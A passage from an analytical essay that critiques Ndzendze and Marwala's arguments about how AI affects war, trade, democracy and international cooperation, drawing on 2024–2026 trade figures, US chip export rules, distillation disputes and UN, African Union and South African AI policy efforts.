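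The usual remedy is to convert the measures to a common scale before adding them. For example, one could use each country's share of the two countries' combined total. Country A would then have 78% of the innovation score, 49% of the patents and 91% of the export share, an average of about 73%. Someone would still have to decide whether patents matter as much as exports, but readers could see that decision.

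The score also leaves out funding for AI research and the number of AI engineers relative to population. The authors write that realists should look at both, but they exclude them because they want to measure outputs. The score is a poor measure of what a government can actually use, which neoclassical realists care about, because patents and exports belong mostly to companies. Google's patents, for example, still counted as American when its employees protested against Maven.

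Even a corrected score would not predict what either country will do. A lead might make a government feel secure enough to negotiate or confident enough to attack. Ndzendze and Marwala acknowledge a debate about whether technology decides wars, and offer the score only as an estimate of which country has the advantage.

### Hegemonic stability theory with AI

In their version of hegemonic stability theory, Ndzendze and Marwala expect war to become more likely when the leading state's advantage in military spending on AI declines considerably. They illustrate this with another graph of hypothetical figures, in which wars occur at the same three points as in their graph of ordinary military spending. The graphs help explain the hypothesis but are not evidence for it.

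Elsewhere in the chapter they give a different version of the idea, in which conflict should become less likely near the state with the most advanced military AI, and in its sphere of influence, as long as that state's relative economic size holds steady or grows. If the American economy kept its lead while China caught up in military AI spending, one version would predict continued peace and the other a growing danger of war.

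They also suggest that total military spending can stand in for AI spending, because fully autonomous military AI is unlikely for the foreseeable future. This would make the hypothesis easier to test, but its predictions would then be the same as the older theory's.

Their main real-world example is from 2017, when China received 48% of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups, more than the United States did. A trade war between the two countries followed. The timing suggests a possible link, but the example involves start-up funding and tariffs, not military spending and war. China's rise in many other industries could also explain the dispute.

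A proper test would need yearly figures for military AI spending in the leading state and its rivals over several decades, using one definition of AI. The chapter gives figures for only one point in time, with North America accounting for 45% of military AI research and development and the Asia-Pacific region for 30%. Yearly figures would be hard to collect because governments keep some of this spending secret and companies do much of the work. Researchers would also have to decide beforehand how large a decline counts as "considerable", how soon war should follow and which regions belong to the leader's sphere. They could then compare periods when the lead shrank with periods when it did not.

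Ndzendze and Marwala (2022), in *Conclusion*, propose using language-processing software to study political texts on a huge scale. Such software might identify AI projects in thousands of published budgets and contracts, though it could not find secret ones. A harder problem is that leading states rarely lose their position, so even perfect data would contain few cases of this.

The 2026 war against Iran, in which the American military used the Maven targeting system, counts somewhat against the theory. The authors mention the American presence in the Middle East, especially in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran borders, as part of a possible "Pax Americana", or American-kept peace. If the United States still had a secure lead in military AI, the theory would lead us to expect peace there, but the United States helped start a war.

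A defender could reply that the hypothesis concerns how likely war is, so one war can't refute it, or that the American lead over China may have been shrinking, in which case the theory would have predicted more danger. But Iran was not the rising AI power, and the theory doesn't clearly explain why China's progress would lead the United States to attack a much weaker country. A defender could instead say that dominant states sometimes use force to keep order. Some supporters of hegemonic stability theory think a dominant state must be able to use force to stop others from closing off trade. That may be a better account of dominance, but it gives up the prediction that dominance brings peace.

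### The RAND projections

In their last chapter, Ndzendze and Marwala reproduce a graph from a 2015 report by RAND, an American research organisation. It shows the number of countries involved in violence between states from 1970 to 2040. They see in it a decline since the 1980s, with occasional interruptions. They expect AI to make more conflict digital, with states turning to conventional fighting when cyberattacks fail to achieve their aims.

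Everything in the graph after 2015 is a projection, so more than a third of the period it covers had not happened when RAND published it. It can't confirm that the decline continued, and it isn't evidence that AI would cause a decline. Next to the graph, the book quotes the political scientist Joshua Goldstein, who wrote in 2012 that national armies were not fighting each other anywhere in the world. Russia had invaded Ukraine by the time the book came out.

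Rustad's more recent figures show that international conflicts doubled from four in 2024 to eight in 2025, as several dormant border disputes turned violent. She counts conflicts, whereas RAND counted countries, and one year's rise from such a small number does not prove that the long decline is over. But the rise does make the decline a poor basis for predicting that AI will push war out of the physical world, and most of the killing in Ukraine and Gaza was done with shells and bombs.

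## Whether AI helps or hinders cooperation among states

Liberals explain peace largely by trade and by governments that answer to voters. Ndzendze and Marwala find liberalism useful for understanding AI because it takes account of companies and markets. They also argue that AI will weaken trade ties and voters' control over their leaders. These views are compatible, because if trade keeps the peace, losing trade should make war more likely. Liberals therefore have more reason than others to worry about AI, provided it really has these effects.

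### Trade

The argument about trade has three premises:

1. Trade makes war costly.
2. Automation changes where companies make things, so countries need one another less.
3. The states that this leaves behind have less to lose by fighting.

Suppose a German clothing company makes shirts in Bangladesh because wages there are low. If machines could sew them cheaply in Germany, the company might bring the work home, and the two countries would have less to lose from a dispute. Ndzendze and Marwala present this as a hypothesis, with a diagram but no trade figures.

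The first premise holds only under certain conditions. A government that cared only about costs would attack if

*G* > *C* + *T*,

where *G* is what it expects to gain, *C* is the cost of the fighting and *T* is the trade it would lose. Say that *G* is 10 and *C* is 8. Trade worth 5 would prevent the war, but if automation cut that trade to 1, the war would pay. If the fighting itself cost 20, however, the war would not pay even with no trade at all. So automation matters only for states that are already close to finding war worthwhile.

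*T* also has to be trade with the country under attack, so Bangladesh's trade with Germany would deter it only from attacking Germany, which it is not going to do anyway. African states trade mostly with other continents, so a factory's return to Europe would hardly change what two African neighbours lose by fighting each other. Lost exports could still lead to war for reasons other than opportunity cost, for instance if unemployment tempted a government to look for an enemy abroad.

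The second premise is hard to reconcile with a study that Ndzendze and Marwala cite in their introduction. After eBay introduced a new machine translation system, exports through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17.5%, while there was no difference for Brazil and the European Union, which served as a comparison. That figure comes from a 2018 working paper. The published version, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu's *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, gives 10.9%. According to MIT's *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, this is equivalent to the effect of "making the world 26 percent smaller" on trade in the goods studied.

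The study shows that AI can make trade easier as well as less necessary, while Ndzendze and Marwala's hypothesis includes only the second effect. The study does not refute the premise, because translation software and factory robots are different technologies and some of the eBay sales may have replaced purchases elsewhere.

So far, the effort to build AI has increased trade. Trade in goods such as chips and servers grew by 16% in 2024, 31% in 2025 and 67% in the first half of 2026, according to World Trade Organization (WTO) figures reported in Keaten's *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9% as AI boom offsets* (2026). These goods accounted for 47% of the growth in the value of world goods trade in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026). The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* projected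 that AI could raise the value of all trade by nearly 40% by 2040 if governments narrow the digital divide and keep trade open.

Most of this boom is in equipment for building AI, so it is weak evidence of what will happen once factories everywhere use AI. The boom is also narrow. In *AI-driven trade boom masks broader slowdown*, UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, found that servers and similar machines accounted for about three quarters of the growth in American goods imports in 2025, while textiles and basic consumer goods grew only modestly. This gives some support to the idea that AI leaves countries behind, since poor countries are more likely to export textiles than servers. But imports of these goods still grew, and the WTO expects Africa's exports to rise by 5.6% in 2026.

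Trade between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, has shrunk sharply. American imports from China fell by 29% in 2025, Reuters reported, and China now supplies 9.3% of American imports, compared with more than 20% before the trade dispute of 2018. If opportunity cost matters, this is worrying and close to the outcome that Ndzendze and Marwala feared. But tariffs and distrust explain the decline better than automation does, and neither country has been left behind in AI. Hostility also led to the loss of trade here, which is the reverse of the order in their argument.

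The war against Iran fits the first premise better. Losses deter a government only if it has to bear them, and after decades of sanctions the United States had almost no trade with Iran to lose. Much of the economic damage fell on other countries, and the WTO expects the Middle East's exports to fall by 17.2% in 2026.

Ndzendze and Marwala describe a second way AI could lead to conflict. A state could use AI to predict what people in a country allied with its rival want to buy, and then sell it to them. The ally would then have more to lose from opposing the seller and would hesitate to help the rival. This argument depends on AI increasing trade between hostile camps, while their main argument depends on AI reducing trade. Both could happen in different places, but the overall effect on peace would then be unclear.

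### Voters

In the monadic version of the democratic peace thesis, voters restrain leaders from starting reckless wars. Ndzendze and Marwala argue that AI weakens this restraint because manipulated information can leave voters unsure whether a threat is real, and because drones can replace soldiers, which makes leaders less dependent on public consent.

Their example of manipulation is the Bush administration's claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which helped win over the American public and Congress. The example is weak because the manipulation didn't require AI. Marwala's own example has the same weakness. In *AI and International Relations*, a 2023 article from the United Nations University, he describes a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, as a deepfake, which is a fake made with deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers).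 But someone had made the video by slowing down real footage by 25% and changing the pitch so that she seemed to slur her words.

AI makes convincing fakes easier to produce, but it's not obvious that this makes war more likely. Voters who have learned to distrust videos may also distrust a genuine video of an enemy's atrocities, which would make it harder to win their support for a war. The same technology can help the public to organise. Ndzendze and Marwala mention the protests of 2019, coordinated largely through social media, which brought down leaders in Bolivia, Iraq and Puerto Rico. The argument about drones is stronger because it doesn't depend on deceiving voters. Even voters who know all the facts have less reason to object to a war if they expect none of their own soldiers to die.

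Ndzendze and Marwala also point to a broader correlation between the spread of AI and a fall in the number of countries that qualify as free. Their source is Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. It counted 2020 as the fifteenth consecutive year of decline. But AI can't have caused the first years of the decline, because by their own account it began after 2005 and deep learning has dominated AI only since 2010. Convincing deepfakes came even later.

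AI could have worsened a decline already under way, for instance through the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. But smartphone use and China's economy also grew over those years, and each would show a similar correlation with the decline. A better test would compare countries to see whether democracy suffered more where AI arrived earlier. Even a clear result would not show that AI leads to war, because that also depends on whether the democratic peace thesis is true.

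### Bluffing

In the book's conclusion, Ndzendze and Marwala describe AI as improving information rather than corrupting it. States sometimes go to war because they overestimate their own strength or fall for a bluff. Repeating an argument Ndzendze made in 2018, they write that AI will let governments calculate one another's military strength more precisely, so the weaker side will see that it would lose and avoid fighting.

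That may hold for the weaker side. But the stronger side might have held back only because it was unsure of winning, and better information would remove its doubts. Counting an enemy's missiles also reveals little about whether it intends to use them. AI can also help a side deceive its opponent. Marwala mentions in his 2023 article that he and Evan Hurwitz built software agents in 2007 that could bluff at poker.

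### Shutting out foreign AI

Under AI protectionism, a state restricts foreign AI products or rivals' access to its own. Democracies such as the United States and India have banned Chinese apps and devices to protect their open societies. Ndzendze and Marwala see a paradox in this, because the bans restrict what citizens can buy and so make these democracies a little more like the governments they fear. States have closed their markets before, mostly during wars, slumps or the Cold War, as with the American embargo on Cuba. Ndzendze and Marwala ask what a full AI embargo would look like.

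The paradox is real but smaller than it seems, because few liberals think people have a right to buy anything at all, and a ban on an app that passes private messages to a foreign government could protect liberty. A ban based on an app's country of origin, without evidence of harm, would be more worrying. Dictatorships also shut out foreign technology, and the book describes how China's restrictions on Google and Facebook helped Chinese companies grow.

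A recent American rule helps answer their question about an embargo. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia's chips in other countries without importing them. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

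The rule is AI protectionism, but it hardly fits the paradox. It takes nothing from ordinary American consumers and instead restricts companies that own data centres, some of them in countries that have no quarrel with China. A realist can easily explain it as an attempt to slow a rival. It also shows that interdependence can be used as a weapon. China's reliance on American chips gives the United States a way to put pressure on it, but each time the United States does so, China has more reason to make its own chips.

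The dispute over distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a closer fit. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. In the same article, one American official called it the main reason that Chinese models had caught up, while two people who know the Chinese industry called it one factor among several.

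To stop distillation, American companies would have to watch their customers more closely and turn some away, which would restrict an open society a little. Several of the accused companies publish models that anyone can download. Ndzendze and Marwala hoped that open-source software and global collaboration would lead to "AI integration" and so protect interdependence. They probably did not expect companies from an authoritarian state to do so much of the sharing.

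### How institutions could help

If trade and voters are unreliable, international institutions might still help states to cooperate. The chapter on liberalism says little about how. Its main examples are the League of Nations and the United Nations, and it does not cite the most influential account, Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984). (A later chapter cites Keohane, but only on the dilemmas of a dominant state.)

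Keohane accepted the realist assumptions that states are selfish and that nobody can force them to keep agreements. He argued that states often fail to cooperate even when all would gain, because they lack information about one another, can't tell who is cheating and find each new agreement hard to negotiate. Institutions can reduce these problems by collecting information, monitoring behaviour and providing a standing forum with settled rules, so that governments don't have to start from scratch each time. A state that cheats also damages its reputation in future negotiations.

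The value of monitoring is easy to show with an invented example. Two governments promise to test dangerous AI systems before using them. Each gains 3 a year if both keep the promise and 1 if neither does. A government that cheats while the other complies gains 5. Once the other side discovers the cheating, neither complies again. Let *d* be how much a government values next year compared with this year. If discovery takes one year, keeping the promise pays when

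3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*),

which means that *d* must be at least 0.5. If discovery takes two years, *d* must be at least 0.71. An institution that catches cheats sooner therefore makes cooperation possible between less patient governments.

AI may be a hard case for this theory. The calculation assumes that the two governments will keep dealing with each other indefinitely. If one believes that a few years' lead would give it a permanent advantage, it will care much less about its reputation afterwards. AI programs are also easier to hide than missiles, although large data centres are not.

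Institutions weaken, too, when powerful members lose interest. The WTO has the features that Keohane described, and its basic rule is that a member should offer all the others the same tariff. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (March 2026) estimated that 72% of world trade still took place on those terms. That share has fallen, but Keohane could point out that most trade still followed the rule after a year of tariff disputes.

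### Who writes the rules

Ndzendze and Marwala expect early adopters of AI, and especially the states that invent it, to write its rules. They note that the countries with the most AI patents have also tended to publish AI policies. The Pentagon issued five ethical principles for military AI in 2020, and China set out a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI laws and ethics by 2025. They add that companies have also tried to shape international regulation.

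The European Union is a counterexample. It adopted the first comprehensive AI law in 2024, although American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Companies must follow the law to serve European customers, so a large market can give a government influence over rules even if little of the technology is developed there.

Ndzendze and Marwala draw on the English School, a mainly British tradition in international relations, to discuss the role of groups. Its best-known thinker, Hedley Bull, distinguished an international system from an international society. States form a system if each has to take the others' behaviour into account, and a society if they also accept common rules and institutions and see an interest in keeping them. In the nineteenth century, European states dealt with China constantly but excluded it from their society because they judged that it fell short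 of their "standard of civilisation".

Ndzendze and Marwala think that like-minded states are forming "AI communities", with the United States and its allies on one side and China and Russia on the other. They argue that shared culture and identity explain these groups better than trade or type of government does. Their evidence for this is mixed. They write that the United States tried to coerce its closest intelligence allies, such as Britain and Canada, into avoiding Chinese technology, which would have been unnecessary if a shared identity were enough to align them. They also describe how European regulators investigated Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, even though the United States is an ally.

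The two sides are not wholly separate, however. In 2024 China supported a US-sponsored UN resolution on safe AI, and the United States supported a Chinese-sponsored one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Neither resolution is binding, so supporting them required little of either country. In Bull's terms, they suggest at most a thin international society.

### The United Nations, the African Union and South Africa

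In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss rules. The panel could provide the shared information that Keohane thought important, and the Dialogue could make bargaining easier. But neither has the power to inspect AI systems, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. An institution can work without its most powerful member, but an agreement on advanced AI would achieve much less without the United States, where companies build many of the best models.

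Marwala had called for more than this in his 2023 article for the United Nations University, which he heads. He wanted robust international agreements, fair access to AI's benefits and governance that can adapt as the technology changes, but he did not explain how to persuade the leading states to accept them. He also wanted data to move freely across borders. This could help researchers in poor countries, but it could also let rich companies collect data there and keep most of the profit. His book with Ndzendze warns about this kind of exploitation, so he needs to say what poor countries would get in return.

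The African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It encourages member states to write their own AI policies and to work together on skills, data and computing power, but it can't compel them to. The strategy may be most useful in bargaining with technology companies, which can ignore one small market more easily than fifty-five countries with similar demands, though the members would have to agree on those demands first.

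South Africa's experience shows how hard it can be to make AI policy even at the national level. In early April 2026 its government published a draft AI policy that aimed to make the country a regional leader in AI. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April because its references included publications that did not exist, a typical sign of AI-generated text. A panel of seven experts is now due to help the government try again.

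In *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation* (2026), Ndzendze welcomed the panel but thought the draft was also wrong to give no role to the department of higher education, since AI has changed universities more quickly than most institutions. He asked how two universities could run a joint degree if they disagreed about AI, and how South African officials could vouch for a foreign degree when the student might have used AI to earn it.

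This is a small example of the problem that Keohane described. Universities in different countries cooperate because they trust one another's standards, and they will cooperate less if they can't tell what a degree is worth. The existing international guidance, the Beijing Consensus on AI in education, dates from May 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Ndzendze proposes a "South African Consensus" to take the lead. South Africa could usefully draft one, and if others adopted it, that would be evidence against the view that only the inventors of AI write its rules. But a standard accepted only in South Africa would not help its graduates abroad, so foreign universities would need to help write it.
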